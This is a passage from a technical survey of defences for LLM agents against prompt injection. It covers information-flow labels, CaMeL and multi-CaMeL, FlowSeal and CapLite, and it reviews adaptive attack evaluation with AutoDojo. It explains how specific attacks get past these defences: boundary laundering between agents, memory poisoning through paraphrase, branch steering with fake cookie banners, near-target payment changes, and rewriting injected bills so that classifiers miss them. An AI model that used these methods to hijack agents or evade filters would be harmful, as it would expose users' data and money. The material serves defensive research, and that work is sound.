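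If the user of the email assistant copies the stranger's message into her request and asks the assistant to deal with it, the planner reads the stranger's instructions as part of the user's task. It may then write a program that opens the private folder and sends the files. The interpreter runs this program correctly, and noninterference holds, because the attacker's text has moved from x, the untrusted input, to t, the trusted one. An interface could mark pasted text as untrusted, but people also paste text that they want the agent to follow, such as instructions from a manager.

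Developers can make the same mistake when they connect a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. LLMbda has a stronger theorem, but it also treats unlabelled values as trusted, and as public. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests the opposite choice. Forgetting a label would then make the agent refuse some legitimate actions. Developers would notice those refusals, but they may not notice a missing label that defaults to trusted until somebody exploits it.

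Labels can also disappear while data sits in storage. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes three ways for untrusted text in those notes to lose the record of its origin. The agent may summarise the text and store the summary as its own. A trusted tool may repeat the text in its output. Or an attacker may plant the same claim several times, so that the copies appear to confirm one another. The paper models this process in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and uses a model checker, a program that searches for a sequence of steps that breaks the security rule. In the counterexample it found, the agent writes down untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase.

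The proposed repair bases an item's authority on its origin. A tool's output becomes untrusted if its input was. Only independent trusted parties, or a fresh authorisation from the user for the particular action, can raise an item's status, so repetition doesn't help an attacker. The repair therefore depends on recording the origin correctly when the agent first stores an item, and on the trusted parties being independent. For example, two colleagues who forward the same hostile newsletter don't independently confirm its claims.

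*APPA* (2026) presents another label-based monitor for agents and lists what such a monitor has to trust even if the language model proposes arbitrary tool calls. The list includes the monitor's own code, the declared description of each tool, the services that decide who has authority over what, and every registered routine that cleans or converts data. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong label, which the monitor will then enforce.

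### The correct boundary

An argument about one agent may also fail when that agent becomes part of a larger system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent calls others as tools, and each agent treats its caller as its user. In the paper's demonstration, an orchestrator handles the user's request and delegates to a database agent and a notification agent. All three run CaMeL with GPT-5.2.

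The user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent fetches the records without showing them to its planner. The orchestrator also receives the records as a stored value, has its quarantined model summarise them, and leaves its plan unchanged. But its program then inserts the summary into a written request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

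Each agent follows a plan made from input it treats as trusted, so each has control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole lacks it because text from the database has changed which actions the system takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

These agents ran without data policies, but a policy requiring a trusted recipient might not have helped. The notification agent's planner read the attacker's address in a supposedly trusted request and wrote it into its program, so CaMeL would normally label the address as trusted. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked the email unless it included the attacker's address.

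Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem arises in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. They assume that some request makes an agent call a tool and return the result, and that some other request makes it pass one tool's result to another tool. If the agent with the untrusted tool can call another agent, some request makes it put the untrusted data into its instructions to that agent. If it can only be called, its caller can receive the data and then call it again with instructions that contain the data. Either way, untrusted text reaches a planner. The proof shows that some request exposes the system, but not that every request does.

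To measure how often the problem arises, they built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked cases for each of five models in three configurations and recorded these attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Labels carried between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
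| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, attacks succeeded in about nine of 4,745 runs, all through boundary laundering. Without the demonstration and the proof, an evaluator could have dismissed those nine failures as noise. The low rate doesn't show that the gap is hard to exploit, because nobody adapted the benchmark's attacks to the boundary. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5.5, whose attack success rate of zero without any defence may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance to stronger ones.

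Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries written instructions for the receiving planner. The other carries named values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels attached to values as they pass between agents. In the Slack example, the notification agent's planner would read only a request to send the supplied text to Julie, so the planted instruction could not add an email to its plan.

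Carrying labels across the boundary added little to the loss of utility that CaMeL had already caused. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many of the failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing data that would have shown the need for another step.

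Multi-CaMeL's argument still relies on complete tracking, but its software extends CaMeL's interpreter and inherits the flaw with untaken branches. An instruction could therefore depend on a tool's output but carry a trusted label, and the check on the instruction channel would let it through. The argument also assumes that the agents form a tree, where each has a single caller and they communicate only through calls and replies. The proof does not cover text that agents pass through a shared memory or message queue.

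*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses labels instead of a fixed split between planner and quarantined model. Its subagent may call tools even after reading untrusted data, because information-flow control then restricts which calls it can make. The subagent returns its result to the outer agent as a sealed, labelled value. The outer agent can send this value in a message without reading it, so the outer agent's own label does not change.

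The system builds on LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control, so it depends on the library and the compiler being correct. Garby and colleagues note that there is no machine-checked theorem for the combined system. They also cite AgentDojo results in which it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 8 with them on.

### No model inside the enforcement

In some systems, a language model makes part of the security decision. If the attacker's text can reach that model, the argument from design covers only the rest of the decision. For example, Progent uses a model to write its policy, and by default that model can add permissions after reading tool results. An attacker might persuade it to permit a harmful call by presenting the call as a necessary, already approved part of the task. The code would then correctly enforce the new rule. Narisetty and colleagues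 tried such an attack and it did no better than an ordinary injection, but the argument from design gives no reason why a better one would fail.

Fixing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted removes this route, even if a model writes the policy. Conseca, another system that Narisetty and colleagues compare, builds a policy for each task from trusted context only. The remaining premise is that the initial rules are narrow enough to prevent harm and broad enough for the task. This is hard to satisfy when the task depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting in it to her calendar, the rules have to allow calendar changes from the start. Asking her to approve each change would again rely on CaMeL's premise that the user judges such requests carefully, and an attacker can try to mislead her too.

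*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system designed for assistants that hold one person's private records and talk to other people, some of whom try to extract those records. Code intercepts every attempt to write or share something outside. It allows writes to approved recipients and blocks writes to banned ones. For everybody else, the last check before data leaves is a separate model, the content checker. The code sends it the relevant private records and the proposed text, and it answers SAFE or BLOCKED.

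Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the content checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof establishes that the check always runs, but whether private text leaks still depends on how often the checker is wrong. They identify paraphrase as the checker's main weakness, because it can miss a private fact that the agent has reworded or included in a longer sentence. The checker also blocks some harmless messages that only mention a record by name. Shim and colleagues suggest running a simple pattern matcher first, which would speed up the easy cases but would not recognise a paraphrase.

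Tests are the only evidence for that part of the system, and their results are fairly encouraging. Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked. In one attack, the outsider presents the request as joint work on a shared document. This attack leaked 52.2% of items from an agent that relied on elaborate written privacy instructions, compared with 0.5% with FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues then replaced the checker with fixed answers to see how much depended on it. When the answer was always SAFE, leakage in the same attack rose to 24.9%. When it was always BLOCKED, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for permission. The full system completed 72.4% of them. Blocking every message to an unknown recipient should have prevented all leakage, but leakage was still 1.3%, so either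 the model that scored the runs made mistakes or some information left by another route.

Asking the owner instead of a model can also reduce how much authorised data the agent delivers. In a separate test, the owners agreed to share their data whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal's agent delivered 32.7% of the authorised items, while agents with other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. The gap arose mainly because FlowSeal's agent asked for permission less often.

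Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so these results do not apply to an agent under injection. They write that an injection could make the agent give out private information without invoking the defence. If so, FlowSeal fails as a reference monitor, because code that intercepts every outgoing call would run regardless of what the agent had read. Even if nothing can bypass the interceptor, an injection could include instructions on how to word the message that the checker has to judge.

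A fixed policy therefore cannot always replace a model, but a designer can limit what the model's mistakes allow. *APPA* requires any routine that relabels data to stay below a ceiling that the developer declares in advance. If the ceiling for a classifier of incoming email is "suspicious", the classifier cannot label any email as trusted, however persuasive the email is. The developer still has to choose the right ceiling for each classifier, and the classifier can still make mistakes below it.

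## Attacks that succeed without breaking the guarantee

All the premises of an argument can hold and the user can still come to harm, because the guarantee covers less than she cares about. Control-flow integrity fixes which actions an agent plans, their order and their conditions. If a plan p allows the set of runs R(p), the guarantee is that

the actual run is in R(p), whatever the attacker's text x is.

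The attacker's text can still determine which member of R(p) occurs, either by supplying an action's arguments, such as the address in Bob's meeting notes, or by affecting a condition that selects a branch. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise leave it for her. The planner writes both branches before the agent reads the invoice, and a false due date on the invoice then triggers immediate payment.

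Neither route requires the attacker to write an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, describes a plan that runs exactly as the user intended, except that the transfer goes to an attacker's bank account. A detector that looks for commands would miss this attack because it contains none.

### Branch steering in computer-use agents

A computer-use agent repeatedly takes a screenshot and decides where to click or what to type. Each screenshot is a chance for injection because it may contain an attacker's text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write the entire program before the agent takes any screenshots. While the program runs, a quarantined vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, supplies the facts the planner lacked.

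The plan must cover every screen the planner can predict. At each step, the planner's program has the quarantined model describe the screen. A second call compares this description with a condition the planner predicted, such as a visible cookie notice, and the interpreter takes the branch that matches the result. That branch may then click at coordinates the quarantined model returned. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on the quarantined model's output.

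An attacker who can falsify that output can choose which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The planner's program doesn't change, and it already contained every click in the run. But a click at given coordinates may log in, delete data or open a hostile site, depending on what is displayed there. Policies like CaMeL's are therefore hard to write for clicks, unlike for sending a message to a named address, which is the same act in any context. Foerster and colleagues ran their system without any such policies.

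Most browsing plans include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, and their first attack exploits it. The attacker makes an advertising banner they control look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model reports the banner's position, and the planned click takes the agent to the attacker's site. The planner cannot limit the routine to trusted pages because it gets no information about which page the agent is on. Without further defences, the attack succeeded whenever the plan handled cookies in the usual way. It failed against some plans that searched only for buttons, which an image banner cannot contain.

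Foerster and colleagues then added two redundancy checks. DOM Consistency uses a second model to check the proposed click against the instruction and the page's internal structure, the document object model (DOM). The DOM labels standard image banners "Advertisement", but an advertiser who supplies HTML can replace the label. Multi-Modal Consensus adds another model to compare the screenshot with the first model's output. In ten runs each, DOM Consistency flagged the image-banner attack six times and Multi-Modal Consensus flagged the HTML attack five times. Both checks also raised false alarms on three of eight harmless browser tasks, usually because they mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one.

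The second attack alters the pixels of a banner so that the quarantined model picks the wrong link and gives a plausible reason. On a drug-information site, the agent clicked one particular drug instead of the natural products database the user wanted. Multi-Modal Consensus missed this even at a setting that tolerated many false alarms. The attack used the internals of an open-weight model, and the demonstration covers a single page, so it shows that the check can fail but not how often.

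Control-flow integrity still limits what branch steering can achieve. One false observation in a routine step is enough to send the agent to a hostile site or into a dead end. According to Foerster and colleagues, a fraudulent transfer would require a user task that already includes a transfer, a logged-in agent, and at least two consistent deceptions, one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button. Stealing data would require a plan that reads something and later sends something. They derived this ranking of difficulty from the structure of the plans and tested only the easier attacks.

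The utility tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, undefended and limited to 15 steps, solved 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. With Claude reading the screen under a fixed plan, the agent completed 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

For the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Foerster and colleagues report an improvement over all tasks from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the defended agent had three attempts and the undefended agent one. With one attempt each, the defended agent scores about 22% by their counts. The fixed plan used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and Multi-Modal Consensus raised this to 6.6 times.

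### Documents that the user asks the agent to obey

Some attacks fall outside the guarantee even in AgentDojo's bank, where tools have clear meanings and policies can check their arguments. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own agent, RANDORI, on each pairing of the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, three times with each model, although some CaMeL runs did not finish. The table separates the 97 pairs in which planning before reading should stop the attack from the 47 in which stopping it depends on enforcement.

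| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack (of 48) | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded, 97 pairs | Attacks that succeeded, 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 65.0% | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 63.4% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 59.5% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 60.2% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
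| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 56.2% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 71.1% | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 72.2% | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 30.0% | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 41.5% | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

Attacks on RANDORI with endorsement succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it instructs, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment tool accepts only trusted arguments, so the program has to endorse what it reads in the file. It does so on the user's instruction, and the attacker's account number then passes the check. GPT-5.2 ran this pair three times and paid the attacker twice, so the overall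 success rate of 0.15% understates the risk on this task.

Without endorsement, the check on payments blocks this attack whatever the file contains. The runs without endorsement add little evidence for that, because they didn't include GPT-5.2 and the other two models had resisted every attack anyway. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on a file, and without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

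With its policies off, CaMeL allowed five attacks, including two among the 97 pairs that planning should have stopped. Both came from the program with a branch for every tool. The contents of a file determined which branch ran, so the attacks no longer needed an unplanned action.

Turning the policies on stopped every attack but nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed with each model. RANDORI avoided such a loss partly through endorsement, which also let the two attacks through.

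### Near-target injection

An attacker can also ask for something close to what the user wants. Gong, Wang and colleagues call this near-target prompt injection in *On Task, Off Track* (2026). In one of their banking examples, the user asks for a recurring payment to a given account for the amount she usually pays for Spotify. The correct call pays 50 on the first of April. A conventional test attack would ask the agent to change her password, whereas a near-target attack asks it to pay 51 or to pay a day later.

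To build their benchmark, NTBench, Gong and colleagues gave an LLM a correct result for each task and had it propose similar results that were incorrect or harmful, along with an instruction to induce each one. Human experts audited a sample and confirmed between 87% and 98% of these targets, depending on the type. Seven models then faced the same attacks, with three attempts per case. The agent tests used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require planning during the run and include useful instructions from third parties. The ranges of ASR@3 across the models were:

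| Setting | Conventional targets | Incorrect near-targets | Harmful near-targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 0.3–15.5% | 9.6–51.3% | 4.1–32.8% |
| AgentDojo | 1.5–5.9% | 7.5–32.4% | 2.8–12.8% |
| AgentDyn | 0.0–6.3% | 16.5–43.4% | 4.0–21.1% |

Both kinds of near-target attack succeeded more often than conventional attacks for every model in every setting. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of conventional attacks on language tasks but 36.7% of those with incorrect near-targets. The attacks were not adapted to any model, so the difference comes from the content of the injected instructions.

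The agent figures are less directly comparable because a near-target attack counted as successful as soon as the agent made the matching tool call, while a conventional attack had to change the state of the simulated environment. Many incorrect targets would also do little harm, such as a payment that goes out one day late. The agents ran without architectural defences, so the tests don't directly measure how well those defences work.

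The Spotify example suggests how such a defence would perform. The agent has to find the usual amount in the transaction history, and the attacker can write in the subject line of a transfer. A plan made in advance cannot distinguish 50 from 51. A policy would allow both amounts if it checked only the recipient, and block both if it required a trusted amount.

### Harm through text alone

Some attacks need no tool call because the harm comes from what the user reads. Targets in NTBench's language tasks include a summary of an illness that omits most of its symptoms and a line of code that turns off a certificate check. On code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol followed none of the conventional attacks, but it followed 56.6% of those with incorrect near-targets and 49.5% of those with harmful near-targets. A user who trusts such an answer carries out the damaging step herself, and no monitor checks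 her action first.

Architectural defences usually leave the agent's final answer unprotected. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a system that commits to all write actions, meaning those that change something, before it reads any tool result. The system then allows a write only if the user has stated or confirmed every recipient, amount, object and destination in it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama call this guarantee write integrity and say explicitly that it doesn't cover the final answer. It also doesn't cover dates or the body of a message.

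The goal of one of AgentDojo's travel attacks is only to get a sentence into the agent's final answer, and this attack accounts for 20 of the benchmark's 949 pairs. Xu and colleagues state that CapLite does not defend against it and exclude those pairs from the attack success rate. Their result of no successful attacks in 13,935 runs therefore covers only the other 929 pairs, each run with 15 models.

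Some recorded successes of this kind do no real harm. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's evaluation was a travel case in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. The scorer counted this as a success because the quotation contained the attacker's string, but a user who had asked for the reviews might have wanted that answer.

Extending noninterference to the answer would not help, because it would require the same summary for every email. The user wants an accurate summary, but a label records where text came from, not whether it is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) reflects this limit in its model of the dual-LLM pattern, where the attacker cannot add a tool call but can choose the quarantined model's answer to each query. That answer can depend on anything in the query, including secrets.

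### What stricter guarantees cost

CapLite's guarantee extends to arguments. In the Spotify request, its rule would stop the payment of 51 because the user never mentioned that amount. She never mentioned 50 either, so the agent would have to ask her before paying it. The rule would not stop the attack that moves the payment by a day.

Averaged over 15 mostly small models, CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack and CaMeL completed 27.2%. An undefended agent completed 50.2%, but 16.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan lacked a write that the task needed. Requests for confirmation account for only 8% to 12% of failures, so the grounding rule is not the main reason for the gap. Xu and colleagues counted every such request as a failure, but some of those tasks would have succeeded if a real user had answered. CapLite's plans also cannot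 loop over records or branch on what the agent finds. CaMeL did better with the two larger Gemma models, which could write programs that do both.

Defences lose more tasks when users leave details for the agent to find. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence whose decision about a proposed value stays the same however an attacker rewords the untrusted text. On AgentDyn requests that leave a parameter open, ROPE completed 44.2% of tasks with an attack success rate of 0.6%. DRIFT, the best of the other defences with low attack success, completed 24.2%. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn task even without an attack. A better design can therefore recover some of the lost tasks. But ROPE's invariance applies only to a given proposed value, so an attacker may still be able to change which value the agent proposes.

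Another strict measure is to withdraw tools. Dongol proves that if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, no injected call can leak data beyond what the task discloses. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that the attacker cannot observe timing. An agent that has to reply to an email can no longer do so. Dongol notes that the security criterion doesn't measure this loss, and that a monitor that refused every call would count as perfectly secure.

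User approval makes such tasks possible again, but an attacker can also exploit it. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval permits the next call to the sending tool, whatever its arguments. If the model follows a planted instruction after the approval but before sending the reply, it can use that call to send private data. The monitor then blocks the real reply because the injected call has used up the approval.

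Requiring the user to approve the exact message closes this path almost completely. The injected call succeeds only if the private data are identical to the approved reply, in which case the same message goes out one step early. Only an attacker who can time the messages learns whether the two were equal. This leak is tiny, but the user has to read every message and may start approving them out of habit, a risk Willison describes.

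### Whether the guarantee should cover these cases

Garby and colleagues consider the document-directed payment out of scope for information-flow defences, and they report that CaMeL's developers also place it outside their threat model. When a user tells an agent to do what a file says, she gives the file her authority. To refuse, the agent would have to judge from the wording that the request is suspicious, so it would again depend on the attacker's text, which the design was meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues also say that four independent systems left the same few cases unsolved, and they take this as evidence of a limit on the whole approach. The failures overlap less than this suggests, since only LLMbda and CaMeL are said to have failed on the payment. TACIT, a system based on Scala's type checker, failed only on the hotel-review case, which is also one of the two failures that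 FIDES discounts.

Dongol gives this view a formal basis. He compares the agent A with a reference agent R that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Let A(s, x) be what the attacker sees when the user's private data are s and the attacker's text is x. In simplified form, A is relatively secure if, for all s and s′,

A(s, x) ≠ A(s′, x) for some x implies R(s, x′) ≠ R(s′, x′) for some x′.

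An injection must not reveal anything about the private data that the attacker could not have learned by using the task as intended. Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar does not violate this requirement, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. An injection that obtains a password reset code does violate it, because the task never discloses the code.

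This spares developers from writing a release policy for each task, which ordinary noninterference would require for such an assistant. But it permits whatever the task discloses by design, including a calendar sent to someone who never asked for a meeting. It also covers only leaks, because Dongol excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. A payment to the wrong account would therefore not count as a violation.

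Gong and colleagues instead judge a system against the user's request. They consider it robust if it completes the request without being redirected into a wrong answer or an unauthorised action. The diverted payment clearly fails that standard, because the user authorised the payment of her bill and did not knowingly authorise the attacker's replacement. Excluding such cases also excludes many of the tasks agents are meant for, since people delegate partly to avoid looking up the details. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that attacks succeed far more often when the request leaves those details to content that attackers can reach.

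An assessment of a product that pays bills should include forged bills, even though a theorem has to limit its scope and Garby and colleagues are right that labels cannot tell a forged bill from a genuine one. Only three of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks require the agent to act on a file, whereas nearly every request to such a product would. The product's developer could forbid endorsement and ask the user to approve each exact payment. This would bring the recipient and the amount back under the guarantee, but the user would still have to notice that the account number was wrong.

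## How adaptive evaluation works and what it has found

The problem with static testing first came up in research on image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers reported that many defences against this were highly robust to fixed attacks, but Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that these defences broke once the attacker adapted to them. The standard attack follows the gradient, which measures how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. Some defences had only made the gradient uninformative, which stopped the standard attack, but an attacker could still find misleading images in another way.

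In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, all of which had already gone through adaptive evaluation. *AutoDojo* cites both studies as a reason to test agent defences against attackers who adapt. The 2020 result shows that an evaluator can adapt an attack to a defence and still miss the version that works.

For images, an algorithm that needs little compute usually breaks a weak defence more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that no such algorithm exists for language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust a sentence by tiny amounts, and automated attacks are slow, need a lot of compute and are often less effective than skilled people. Evaluators of agent defences therefore have to design the attacker, and their results depend on that design.

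### Designing the attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and gets back either the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs or just the final text. Someone who plants text in emails may not see even the final text. The attacker in *AutoDojo* learns only how many times an injection worked, because a thief who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

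How much an attacker knows about the defence can vary separately from its access to the model. AutoDojo's attacker knows the general families of defence from published research, but not which one the agent uses, if any. In one attack, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. They also held a public competition in which participants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live but did not know whether a defence was in place.

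The budget matters because extra attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), built *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended version of AgentDojo, for research on agent hijacking. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary of the institute's tests by the software company Weights & Biases, reports that average attack success rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated each attack several times.

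*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tested an attacking LLM across 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0–1% of cases on its first turn, and in 8.3–19.0% when it had 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses. The defender remembered nothing between rounds, so the attacker in effect had 15 separate chances. Fifteen independent attempts that each work 1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 14% of cases. Much of the increase could therefore come from repetition. Measuring the effect of feedback would require comparing attackers with and without it over the same number of attempts.

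The evaluator must also decide what the success rate should measure. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, no more than 2.4% of submissions against the defence MELON succeeded on any of six models, yet competitors beat every challenge. The share of submissions that succeed reflects how well entrants did on average, including those with little skill, rather than how well the best entrant did.

Averages over scenarios can hide as much variation as averages over entrants. Jain and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about equally resistant overall, with attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The confidence intervals for these two rates are wide (36–80% and 1–30%) but do not overlap.

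### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by their effect on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing new ones. Nasr and colleagues use this loop to describe attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort.

Gradient attacks need white-box access. They estimate which token substitutions should make the harmful output more likely, then test them. GCG, the best-known method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapted both GCG and TAP, a black-box search method, to AgentDojo, and targeted open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models so that gradients were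 available. TAP did better, according to *AutoDojo*.

In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five tries per session, showing it the target's response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for every case. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, scores stayed low until the model found a few partly successful attacks. Scores then rose abruptly as the model refined those attacks, so an evaluator who had stopped before the rise would have judged the defence robust.

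Search attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and use an LLM to rewrite the better ones, much as an evolutionary algorithm mutates its fittest members. The attacking model's weights stay fixed. Human attackers follow the same loop informally and can add ideas that no earlier candidate contained.

The loop works poorly if attacks are scored only as successes or failures. While every candidate fails, they all get the same score, and the search becomes random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore also gave their search attack the agent's output and a separate LLM's rating from 1 to 10.

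### AutoDojo's algorithm

*AutoDojo* describes a search attack that runs without human help, so that other researchers can repeat it on new defences. It starts from a place v where the attacker can write, such as a hotel review, and a goal g, such as a payment to the attacker. Let C be a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read v. The score of a candidate text x is

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out g in case c when x stands in v], summed over all c in C.

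Each request adds 1 to the sum if the attack works for it and 0 otherwise. If five requests lead an agent to the same review, and the text hijacks the agent under three of them, the text scores 3.

AutoDojo pools users' requests because a real attacker plants one text without knowing what users will have asked the agents that read it to do. Pooling also helps the search, since a text that works reliably ranks above one that worked once by luck.

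The algorithm keeps a leaderboard of candidates and their scores. It fills the leaderboard at the start with texts from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's fixed one, and then repeats three steps:

1. An optimiser LLM reads the top five entries, considers why they worked or failed, and guesses what kind of defence may be active.
2. It writes one new candidate, usually by changing one element of a leading entry or combining two entries. If recent changes have stopped helping, it must switch strategy.
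3. The defended agent runs with the new candidate under each request in C, and the candidate joins the leaderboard with its score.

After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best text it wrote itself. It never returns a starting text, even one that scored higher, because its developers wanted to measure what adaptation adds. As a result, its ASR is sometimes lower than the static attack's. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate.

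### Ten defences under AutoDojo

AutoDojo tested ten defences on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. It left out the office suite because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases, which would have given the search little to learn from. The table shows the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini, with the range for the other four models in the last column.

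| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR | AutoDojo ASR, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 1.8–34.7% |
| Reminder | prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 1.0–29.6% |
| Spotlighting | prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 1.8–36.2% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 1.0–30.1% |
| PIGuard | filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.8–10.5% |
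| ProtectAI | filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 1.3–7.2% |
| DataFilter | filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 1.5–26.5% |
| Progent | limits on actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.5–4.6% |
| DRIFT | limits on actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.0–9.0% |
| CaMeL | limits on actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3–1.8% |
| ROPE | limits on actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.3–3.9% |

Results for PIGuard, a classifier that removes sentences resembling injections, changed most between static and adaptive attacks. It stopped every static attack on all five models, but AutoDojo got past it in 28.0% of cases with GPT-4o-mini. Most of those successes came from banking, where the rate was 56.3%, compared with 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel.

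*AutoDojo* describes one banking case in detail. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker controls the bill's text. The static attack addresses the assistant directly, so PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version presents the attacker's account as part of the bill's ordinary payment details. PIGuard passes this version on unchanged because the classifier detects instructions, and no sentence in the new text reads as one.

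The choice of model affects these results as much as the defence does. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so even an ineffective defence would have looked excellent in a static test on that model.

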